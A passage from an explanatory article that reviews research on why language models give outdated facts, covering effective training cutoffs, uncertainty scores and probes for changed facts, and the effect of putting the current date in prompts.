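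OLMo2's training text is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also count the years in it. The most common year after the word "In" was 2008 in a sample from the main stage of pretraining, and 2010 in a sample from the smaller, more carefully chosen set used at the end. These counts show how much of the text concerns earlier years, but they don't show when the pages were written, because many of the phrases must come from newer pages about past events.

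Effective cutoffs are not always earlier than the published date. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, *Re-Search* (2026) cites a developer summary that points to about May 2025 and an audit of the model's behaviour that estimates July 2025. The developer's date covers only some of the data, so the two may not conflict. The training text of the largest closed models is secret, so nobody can check it the way Cheng and colleagues checked RedPajama.

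### Llama 2 answered as of 2019

A model can fit an old Wikipedia page well without giving old answers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested the answers themselves. The researchers extracted dated tables from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20,148 questions about them, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. In a manual check of 200 questions, 92.5% were correct. The questions didn't mention a year, so the researchers could compare each reply with the right answer for every year to see which year it matched best.

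Llama 2's answers matched the correct answers for 2019 best, although its training text ran to September 2022. The table gives scores for the version with 70 billion parameters, from 0 to 100, based on how much the words of a reply overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Treatment of Llama 2 70B | Match with 2021 answers | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|---|
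| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Told to answer as of 2022, with five examples | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the latest answer it could produce | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The last column somewhat overstates accuracy, because a reply has many chances to match when the answer has changed a dozen times. Even so, the untreated model gave an answer that was correct for some year far more often than it gave the correct answer for 2022.

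Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions that it already had some chance of answering correctly for 2022, to draw out stored facts and avoid teaching new ones. None of the examples told the model what year it was. On questions from Wikipedia pages not used in fine-tuning, the score for 2022 rose 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9. This suggests that the newer answers were often in the parameters already and that the model tended to give older ones.

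Naming the year in the prompt, with a few examples, did almost as well. That makes the remedy look less impressive, but it supports the explanation, because a prompt can't add facts to the parameters. Ordinary post-training had not solved the problem. ChatGPT scored 23.8 for 2021, the year of its cutoff, and Tülu 2, an assistant built on Llama 2, scored 19.1, slightly below Llama 2 itself.

The method in the last row of the table comes closest to giving a warning. For each training question, the researchers looked for the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then taught the model to begin its response with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year and the answer. A reader who sees "2019" has a reason to check. The scores in the table cover only the answers, so they don't show whether the stated years were right.

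Fine-tuning could not make Llama 2 fully current. It worked best when the target year was 2019, and models fine-tuned to 2010 or 2015 did better on questions about those years than a model fine-tuned to 2022 did on questions about 2022. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the training text contained too little about the most recent years, but they could not check because Meta had not published it. Some of the 2022 answers must also have become correct only after September 2022, when Llama 2's pretraining data ends.

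*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that models sometimes store a newer fact and still favour the older one, but less often than the results for Llama 2 might suggest. It compared prompts with and without a cue about time in four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only the facts whose newer version a model could recover with the cue. Without the cue, the models favoured the older version of between 4.1% and 10.3% of these facts, with the smallest model having the lowest rate. The cue shifted probability towards the newer fact in all four models, but only slightly.

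The two studies use different questions and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues also chose facts that change unusually often, which gives a model many old answers to pick from. For the four newer models, a better prompt or more fine-tuning of this kind would probably correct only a minority of stale answers. The rest would need newer facts or a warning.

### Grading an answer while it is still true

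A model produces the old name because more of its training text uses that name. Whether the reply includes a warning depends more on post-training.

In post-training, a person or a program scores replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind that scores better. Suppose the grading happens a month after the cutoff, when the minister the model names is still in office. The name alone gets full marks. Adding "this may have changed, so please check" can't improve the score for accuracy, and the reply may lose marks for length or for sounding unsure. The warning becomes useful when the minister leaves office, perhaps a year later, after the grading is over.

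As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the facts in a subject change each year, fewer than 2% will have changed one month after the cutoff, and about 28% after 18 months. A model that never warns would be penalised very little in training, but 18 months after the cutoff it would mislead people in more than a quarter of conversations about those facts.

This argument about incentives predicts only what training does by default. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model twice, once with grades from around the cutoff and once with grades from a year or two later, and counting the warnings in each version's replies. No such experiment seems to have been published.

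The existing evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a 2019 test, and found that its answers shifted towards 2017. They suspect that the test's creators drew heavily on information from that time. So the age of the information in a fine-tuning set can influence which facts a model gives, even when nobody intends it to. The experiment provides no evidence about why models don't warn that a fact may be outdated.

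Grading sometimes happens longer after the cutoff than the argument assumes. Some of Llama 2's post-training data ran to July 2023, ten months after its pretraining text ended. A grader who checked who was governor of Pennsylvania that summer would have marked "Tom Wolf" wrong. But training the model on the obvious correction, "Josh Shapiro", would fix that one fact without teaching the model to warn that others might be outdated. Later grading would encourage warnings only if the grader gave credit for them.

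A developer who trains a model against a fixed answer key from 2019 also rewards the answers that were right in 2019, and still gives no reward for a warning. Some evidence suggests that current models haven't simply learned the answers in such keys. In about 70% of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, models' answers agreed more with present-day facts than with the official key.

Some models have learned to warn that their knowledge may be out of date. In the 2023 FreshQA tests, many of GPT-4's replies opened by mentioning its September 2021 cutoff, presumably because OpenAI's post-training had encouraged it. Developers can put warnings into sample conversations or instruct graders to reward them, regardless of when the grading happens. The argument explains why a model wouldn't learn to give warnings without such effort.

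### Does right-or-wrong grading explain it?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the related and better-known argument that models invent answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

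They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A test with a confidence threshold *t* would deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points when *t* is 0.9. If a model gives its answer a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a less confident model does better by abstaining, which scores zero.

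The argument is convincing for a model that is guessing, but a stale answer is often not a guess. In the example of the two ministers, the model gives the predecessor a probability of 0.947. Even with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, answering has an expected score of about 0.47 points, so the model answers. If the test uses current facts, it loses 9 points. The penalty can't prevent such errors when the model's confidence is wrong. Repeated penalties could teach it to lower its confidence about ministers in general, but only if the training included enough facts that had changed since the cutoff and graded the answers against current facts.

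The argument also concerns abstention, which is different from a warning. A reply that names the minister and adds that the post may have changed hands still gives an answer, so a grader who checks only the name will score it the same as the name alone. Right-or-wrong grading therefore penalises "I don't know", but adding a warning often doesn't affect the score, although a stricter grader may mark it down.

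Kalai and colleagues also explain mathematically why errors arise in pretraining, but their explanation covers stale answers even less well. They show that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, minus some correction terms. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But thousands of pages named Tom Wolf as governor, and under the theory, a model should make few errors on facts that appear so often.

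The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is valid and doesn't account for statements that expire. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 paper. In that version, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training documents can contain, so a model that repeats an old Wikipedia sentence about Wolf makes no error. The 2025 paper acknowledges a related gap. It evaluates each reply using only the question and the answer, and it leaves errors that depend on "hidden context" to future work. The date on which somebody asks a question is hidden context if the question doesn't state it.

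## Why does a stale answer look as confident as a correct one?

A model's confidence in an answer depends on its parameters and the text of the question, and neither changes when the fact does. If a model asked to name the governor of Pennsylvania gives "Tom Wolf" a probability of 95% on the morning of January 17, 2023, it gives the same 95% that afternoon, after Josh Shapiro has taken office. Scores based on those probabilities therefore can't be used to detect the change. Models can still be somewhat less confident about the kinds of fact that tend to change, and the small models that researchers have tested are less confident in stale answers than in correct ones on average. But the two groups overlap too much for a reader to rely on a score when deciding which answers to check.

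### Two ways to measure uncertainty

An uncertainty score reduces a model's output probabilities, or a set of its repeated answers, to one number meant to show how unsure it is. The simplest is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If those tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

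Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. In the earlier example of the two ministers, the predecessor had a probability of 0.947 and the successor 0.053. If each name is a single token, the entropy is 0.947 × 0.054 + 0.053 × 2.944, or about 0.21. If a model lacks the fact and gives ten names 10% each, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. A product that added a warning whenever entropy exceeded 1 would flag the ten-way guess but not the predecessor's name.

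The uncertainty score is low because 95% of the pages agree. Such agreement usually means the answer is correct, and it is also what makes a model sure of the capital of France.

Token entropy also rises when only the wording of an answer is uncertain. "Tom Wolf" and "Governor Wolf" begin with different tokens but give the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several replies, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. If each reply counts equally, ten replies that all name Wolf have a semantic entropy of 0, whatever their wording. Six replies naming Wolf and four naming Shapiro give 0.67, and ten replies that name five different coaches twice each give 1.61.

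In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy to detect answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect, which they describe as only a subset of hallucinations. Most stale answers fall outside that subset, because a name that was once correct and appeared on thousands of pages isn't arbitrary.

### Errors that a model repeats

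In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly such methods do when a model keeps making the same mistake. They gave four open models trivia and science questions and drew 15 more replies for each wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 replies meant the same as the original answer.

The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of each detection method, as a range over the four models and two sets of questions. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

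| Detection method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows partly from the definition. An error that a model repeats in every sample has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require those methods to do worse.

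Larger models seem to have this problem too. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors were much rarer in the larger models, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. The researchers didn't count stale answers separately, and they leave the cause of repeated errors open, but an obvious candidate is an outdated fact that the model has learned well.

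Feeding each answer to a second model as well, and training a classifier on that model's activity, improved detection. This works because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Stale answers may be an exception, because two models trained on similar web text up to similar dates will often have learned the same outdated fact. A second model would therefore help mainly if its effective cutoff were later.

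### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on facts that had changed, using the same 3,511 questions and six open models as in their classification of answers. They claim that a signal inside the model does much better than these scores.

The first step was to label each question as changed or unchanged for each model. A question counts as changed if the person who held the post in the year it names took over after that model's cutoff. The same post can therefore count as unchanged in a question about 2023 and as changed in one about 2026.

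They then recorded the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes, at the first token of its answer. They trained a linear probe on the activations for about 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the question is a changed one.

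The correct answer can be a holder who took over after the cutoff only if the question names a late enough year, so a probe could score well just by detecting "2025" in the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the training and testing using only questions about years after the cutoff. The table shows both results, where AUROC is now the chance of ranking a changed question above an unchanged one.

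| Model | Cutoff used | Probe, all years | Probe, later years only | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sept. 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Sept. 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec. 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
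| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The paper compares the probe with eleven existing methods, including three that check a model's internal activity for signs of error or uncertainty. Their averages over the six models range from 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance.

That comparison is uneven because only the probe was trained on the labels used in the test. One of the other methods is a small neural network meant to recognise false statements. When the researchers trained a network of the same design on the changed-fact labels, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82. So most of the probe's advantage comes from training on those labels.

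### Entropy is not blind to stale answers

According to the paper's summary, models give outdated answers confidently and no existing method can detect them. Its entropy figures only partly support this, because the small models tested were not very sure of the stale names. Mean token entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 7 and 19 tokens.

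The researchers also tried entropy as a filter. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, 55% of the stale answers passed, and 31% of all stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer. That is a serious failure for anyone relying on the filter. But if stale and correct answers had the same spread of confidence, 50% of the stale ones would be above that median, so the 31% figure suggests that entropy is a weak signal but better than chance. At that level, a stale answer would have higher entropy than a correct one roughly 60% of the time or a little more.

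The same figures cast doubt on the paper's explanation that semantic entropy fails because a model returns the same outdated name in every sample. The mean entropy on the first token of the name was 1.99, so many of the sampled replies must have differed.

Entropy can be higher for stale answers and still score only 0.53 because the score comes from a different comparison. It measures how well entropy separates changed questions from unchanged ones, and most of the answers to both were wrong. Adding up the paper's counts for the six models gives 16,991 answers to unchanged questions, of which only 2,615, or 15%, were correct. For changed questions, 72% of the wrong answers were confabulations. The test therefore mostly compares one set of uncertain wrong answers with another.

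Suppose an answer to a changed question has higher entropy than a correct answer to an unchanged one 75% of the time, but higher entropy than a wrong answer to an unchanged one only 46% of the time. If 15% of the answers to unchanged questions are correct and 85% are wrong, the AUROC for detecting changed questions is 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.46, or about 0.50. Entropy would look useless even though it separated changed questions from correctly answered unchanged ones fairly well.

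This explanation leaves one point unresolved. The counts cover questions about all years, and the paper describes the largest group of wrong answers as "training-only". If the test had left that group out, entropy should have scored clearly above chance, given the averages of 1.12 and 2.93. The near-chance result makes sense only if the test included many wrong answers to unchanged questions.

### DynamicQA

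Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar difficulty in an earlier study, *DYNAMICQA*. They expected models to be more uncertain about facts that change, because training text contains several competing answers. They counted each fact's Wikidata edits and compared 2,500 facts with no edits, which they called static, with 2,495 that had more than one. An edit can also be a correction, so the count is only a rough sign that the fact changed. They sampled ten replies to each question from three models with 7 billion parameters.

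| Model | Semantic entropy, static facts | Semantic entropy, changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.71 | 17.35 |
| Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 |
| Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 |

Their formula differs from the simple one above, so the values can be compared only within a row. The differences are small, and for Llama 2 the static facts had the higher entropy. Marjanović and colleagues say their experiments confirm greater internal conflict for changing facts, but these averages barely support that. The models also answered only 7% to 13% of the questions correctly without help. A model that doesn't know who holds a post has no old answer to be confident about, so the study can't show much about facts that a model learned well.

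The paper has firmer evidence that models are less likely to accept a passage's answer when the fact is one that changes over time. The researchers gave each model a passage containing an answer, which in half the cases they had replaced with a similar but false one, and checked whether the model switched to it. Llama 2 switched for 78% of the static facts and 61% of the changing ones, and the other two models showed gaps of 17 to 19 points. Llama 2's semantic entropy before it saw the passage had essentially no correlation with how far the passage shifted its answers on changing facts (0.003), so high uncertainty is a poor guide to which answers a newer document will correct. The number of edits had a modest negative correlation (−0.27). *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture that returns to these experiments,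 calls a fact's tendency to change the most consistent sign that a model will resist a passage.

### What could a model know about a later change?

A probe that reads a model's activations can't literally detect "whether a stored fact has changed since training", which is how Elbadry and colleagues describe theirs. If a chief executive resigns in 2023, a model with a cutoff of September 2022 computes exactly the same activations as it would if the executive had stayed, and only the correct label differs.

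A model can still forecast which facts are likely to have changed since its cutoff. Text from before the cutoff shows that football coaches rarely last long, that some governors face term limits, and that companies seldom change owners. A model from 2022 could therefore predict that a club will probably have a different coach by 2026. Such forecasts would be useful for deciding when to add a warning, and they don't require the model to contain any record of the change itself.

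Zhang and Choi (2023) trained systems to predict how long a fact will stay true. They found that this helped models avoid reciting outdated information and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. *MuLan* (2024) found that models are less confident about changeable facts than about fixed ones, and that simple probes can tell the two kinds apart. So Elbadry and colleagues' probe may be detecting whether a fact can change rather than whether it has changed.

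Other work suggests why a model's stale answers would have higher entropy even if it never learned of the change. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on facts with known dates. An answer's probability was highest when the prompt named a year in which the answer was true, and fell gradually for years further away. A model might therefore give "Wolf" a lower probability when asked about 2026 than when asked about 2020, even if it had learned nothing about Shapiro. Dhingra and colleagues described another cause in 2021. When training text places LeBron James at both the Cavaliers and the Lakers, the model may average the two and have low confidence in either. They also saw signs that entropy rises fastest for facts that change often.

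A stale answer is therefore most confident when one holder of a post dominated the training text for years, as in the example of the two ministers. The model is less confident about a post that changes hands every season, so an uncertainty score is more likely to catch a stale answer there.

### Does the probe read the year?

If the probe makes a forecast, the year in the question is probably one of its main clues. Using only later years reduces this problem, though Elbadry and colleagues say it eliminates it. Llama 2's training data ends in September 2022, and the person who holds a post in 2026 is more likely to have taken over since then than the person who held it in 2023. The type of post is another clue. The paper doesn't report how well a classifier would do with only the year, or with just the year and the type of post, so we can't tell how much of the 0.83 to 0.95 these clues explain.

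One of the paper's experiments shows that information about the year is available at the point where the model forms its answer. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and copied activations from one run into the other to see where this restored the first run's answer. In the early layers, this information was at the year's position in the prompt. By the later layers, it had moved to the name of the organisation or to the position from which the model starts its reply.

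Their main defence is a comparison across twelve pairs of models. For each pair, they took facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs and gave both models identical prompts. Each model had its own probe, which scored that model's activations. The older model's probe gave higher scores in every pair, and the chance that its score exceeded the newer model's ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. Because the prompts were identical, the researchers conclude that the scores must reflect each model's knowledge.

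That doesn't follow, because each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. Llama 2's probe could have learned that questions about 2024 are usually labeled as changed, while the probe for Qwen2.5, whose cutoff is June 2024, could have learned that they usually aren't. The two probes would then give the same prompt opposite scores based on the year alone. Keeping the year fixed doesn't rule this out, because the distance between the year and the cutoff still varies. The appendix repeats the comparison without Llama 2, but that only tests whether one model was responsible for the result.

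The comparison between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 is the hardest to explain with this objection. Their listed cutoffs are only three months apart, in the same year, so a simple rule about the year would treat them almost alike. The result was still 0.992 on 128 samples. But the measure compares raw scores from two separately trained probes, so a small constant difference between the probes' scales could also produce a figure that high.

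The result is also suspiciously clean, because a model doesn't learn every change up to its cutoff. Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to more than 80% of the unchanged questions, and the Wikipedia text it fits best dates from 2019. If a probe measured what the model had learned, its output should often differ from labels that depend only on a date. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the study uses the release month as the cutoff, so the training text must have ended earlier. Pęzik and colleagues found that models frequently have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, so a single date per model is a rough label at best.

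Researchers could easily add a better control by repeating the comparison on facts that did not change between the two cutoffs, with the same years in the prompts. If the older model's probe still gave high scores, it would be responding to the year.

### Separate directions inside the model

The paper's theoretical claim is that a model's activations represent whether a fact has changed along a separate direction, perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. A probe's weights define a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The cosines between the changed-fact probe and the correctness and uncertainty probes were at most 0.136. Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retraining the changed-fact probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.001.

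These tests are weaker than they look, because correctness and uncertainty also pass them. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so the two are clearly related, yet their probes were nearly perpendicular and removing one hardly affected the other. Each layer has thousands of numbers, so a probe can find many different directions that carry much the same information.

The researchers also computed simpler directions by subtracting the average activations of one group of answers from those of another. Measured this way, the direction for changed facts overlapped with the one for uncertainty, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.60. Uncertainty methods do poorly on changed facts in these tests, but the claim that they are blind to such facts "by construction" is too strong, because the geometry doesn't prove it.

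### Removing and amplifying the signal

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the models used it, Elbadry and colleagues took the average activations for stale answers and subtracted the average for correct answers, using only questions about heads of government. They then changed the models' activations along the resulting direction while the models were answering.

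Removing the direction changed few answers. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, and in three other models between 4% and 9% did. Adding a large amount of it lowered the stale name's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, by between 1.7 and 6.5 points in all five models tested. The current holder's logit rose by 4.0 in Gemma 2 9B but by 0.7 or less in the others, and by only 0.03 in Llama 2.

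The researchers conclude that the signal is present but that the model hardly uses it under normal conditions. But it doesn't seem to be a signal of staleness. When they added the same direction to correct answers, three of five models shifted away from the right holder and towards earlier ones. The researchers say the direction reflects competition among possible holders. The probe uses a different direction, and the paper doesn't report how close the two are. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether models use the information the probe detects.

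*When Facts Change* (2025) found something similar in models' ordinary behaviour. In 32% to 45% of cases, models gave an outdated reply to an open question but chose the current answer when it appeared among several options. Some of those choices must be lucky guesses, but the rest are further evidence that a model can store a newer fact and still give the older one.

Elbadry and colleagues also claim that searching only when the probe gives a high score achieves similar accuracy with fewer searches. The section meant to support this contains no such experiment, and the appendix lists the link to search as future work. The probe also needs access to a model's activations, so customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra couldn't run it themselves.

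No one seems to have independently replicated these findings. All six models are small, and some results depend on very few answers. The entropy comparison, for example, included only 18 stale answers from Qwen2.5. The researchers say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. Those models know far more of the facts, so fewer of their answers about unchanged facts would be wrong, and entropy might separate questions about changed and unchanged facts better than it did here. But they have also learned the old names more thoroughly, which could make their stale answers more confident.

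## Does a model know today's date, and does telling it help?

A language model has no clock, so it can only infer the date from its training text or read it in the prompt. Without a date, a model tends to treat the end of its training text as the present, which leaves no apparent gap between its facts and the present to warn about. Telling it the date often gets it to state the right year. A date can also bring out newer facts that the model learned but wouldn't otherwise give, although this seems to work better when the date is in the question than in the system prompt, where developers usually put it. A date can't supply facts the model never learned. Researchers have hardly measured whether dates lead to more warnings.

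### The year implied by verb tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a model's "current year" in two ways. The first was the verb-tense test described earlier. They gave the model phrases such as "In 2024 there" and found the year at which it switched from continuing with "was" and "were" to "is", "are" and "will".

If the past forms get 70% of the probability after "In 2022 there" and 40% after "In 2023 there", and the other three words get the rest, the implied year is 2023. In practice, the five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

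The 13 models in the earlier comparison were base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Adding a month to the phrase reduced their average error from about ten months to nine. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2 7B, which this version of the test placed in January 2029. The pattern also held in sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023", where the verb comes before the year.

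The models seem to learn this from how often each tense accompanies each year in the training text. OLMo2's pretraining has two stages with different text, and the implied year for its 1-billion-parameter version moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second. A count of the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in the same text gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

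### Asking for the year

The second way is to ask the model what year it is, in ten different wordings, and average the answers. Before post-training, OLMo2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the wordings. After fine-tuning on sample conversations, it answered 2023 every time, and the average probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then altered the sample conversations to see what had caused this. When they removed every conversation containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave one year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. When they added 200 to every year in the conversations, the model gave the year as 2223. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to give one consistent year, and the years in the conversations largely determine which one.

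The two kinds of "current year" also appear to work differently inside the model. In OLMo2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that carries the year's effect on tense, and copying it from one prompt to another changed the verb's tense. They found no comparable location for the stated year, because the parts of the model that affected the answer changed with the wording of the question.

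### A prompt changes one year and not the other

Next, the researchers tried to change both years by adding "The current year is" and a target year to the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2 1B fine-tuned with such lines stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched the target in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

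The 1.7% figure understates the prompt's usefulness. Most of the 351 targets are years that no user would supply, such as 1900 or 2223. The year implied by tense always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 targets could have matched, and about six did. Six out of 12 is the more relevant rate for someone who tells a model the real date a year or two after its cutoff.

Results varied among newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B gave the target year every time, and its tense matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. The 9-billion-parameter version also gave the target year every time, but its tense matched in only 1.1% of cases. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the target year in 29.6% of cases, and its tense matched in 25.6%.

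The researchers also tried two methods that change the parameters. They fine-tuned on conversations with shifted years, as in the 2223 example, and they used weight editing, which rewrites a small part of the parameters directly. The table shows the year implied by tense after each method.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
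| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning matched the target year exactly in one of eight models and came within three years in two others. The weight edit came within six years of the target every time, but the edited models still said it was 2022 or 2023 when asked. An edit aimed at the stated year changed that year but left the year implied by verb tense between 2020 and 2023.

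So a model that correctly says it is 2026 may still write other parts of its reply as if it were 2023. But a model could get verb tense wrong and still name the right governor, which makes the study's test of facts more relevant to stale answers.

### Eighteen facts that keep changing

In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues asked models about 18 facts that change over time, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and chancellor of Germany. They then worked out which years each answer would fit. For example, the answer "PyeongChang" for the latest host of the Winter Olympics fits 2018 to 2021.

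The researchers wrote each question in three ways, put them to the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, and graded the answers by hand against the models' 2023 cutoff. Although every question included the words "most recent", the base models gave the current answer 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. They made up an answer the remaining 15% of the time and never declined to answer. The same two models' use of verb tense had implied that the present was 2023 and 2024, so the facts they gave were often years older than that. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's effective cutoff for a subject can fall well before its training cutoff.

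After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and invented answers to 5%. The paper puts the share of current answers at 25%, but doesn't make clear whether that is out of all questions or only those the models answered. The refusals show that post-training can make a model more cautious about changing facts. But these models are small, and "most recent" is an obvious clue that the answer may have changed.

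The researchers also tested whether models connect events with their dates, using phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after OLMo2's cutoff, but the models still predicted a past-tense verb. They did so for all 29 events in the test, which suggests that a model may need the year itself in the text to choose the right tense.

### Putting the date in the question

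In the first studies, adding a date to a question did not improve models' answers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, trained T5-large, a small Google model, on Wikipedia as of February 2023 and then updated it with each month's revisions. When they put "As of May 2023," in front of the questions for that month, accuracy fell sharply. If a question asked for a date, the model tended to repeat the one in the prompt. Kasai and colleagues had also found that inserting a date did not help models answering from stored knowledge.

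This result probably says little about current models. T5-large has 737 million parameters, and without a date it gave the updated answer to fewer than 3% of the questions about changed facts, so it had almost no newer knowledge for a date to bring out. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned it to answer questions using 80,000 examples. Those examples probably didn't begin with a date, so the unfamiliar opening may partly explain why adding the date made its answers worse.

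The best recent evidence comes from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Thousands of addresses changed on the same day, and official tables give the right answer for each. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and identified at least 20 that had learned about the reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date raised this to as much as 100%.

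Those 14 models had the newer fact in their parameters but usually failed to give it in answer to a plain question. This failure was much more common than in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, which found that models favoured an older version of 4.1% to 10.3% of facts when they could have given a newer one. An old address may itself suggest the old map, which could explain part of the difference. The reform was also only a few months old when the training text for some of these models ended, so that text would have contained far more pages with the old provinces.

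Phan and Nguyen then compared different positions for the date, using 80 addresses that didn't mention a province. They counted the replies that gave only the old province, because such a reply gives the user no sign that it is outdated.

- With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. (Reasoning means that a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.)
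- With reasoning switched on and the question itself beginning with "as of" and a date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

These results come from tests that differed in both the position of the date and the use of reasoning. Phan and Nguyen also compared positions directly. For most models, putting the date in the question left fewer old-only answers than putting it in the system prompt. They had not planned this comparison and ran each prompt only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A user can easily apply the finding by starting a question with "As of October 2026".

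Other studies have found both large and small effects. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Phan and Nguyen report that adding a one-line date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases where a model had favoured the older one. But Wallat and colleagues, who tested facts that changed in 2025, found mostly small gains from giving a model both the date and its cutoff. The difference may come from what the models had learned. Phan and Nguyen kept only facts whose newer version the models could produce, whereas a model whose training text ended before 2025 can't have learned about a change in 2025.

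When the newer fact is missing, giving a model the date can at most prompt a warning. A model told that it is October 2026 could compare that with its June 2026 cutoff and mention the four-month gap. None of these studies counted such warnings separately. The old-only count comes closest, but it doesn't distinguish a reply that gives the new province from one that gives the old province and says it may have changed.

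### How a year selects one of several stored facts

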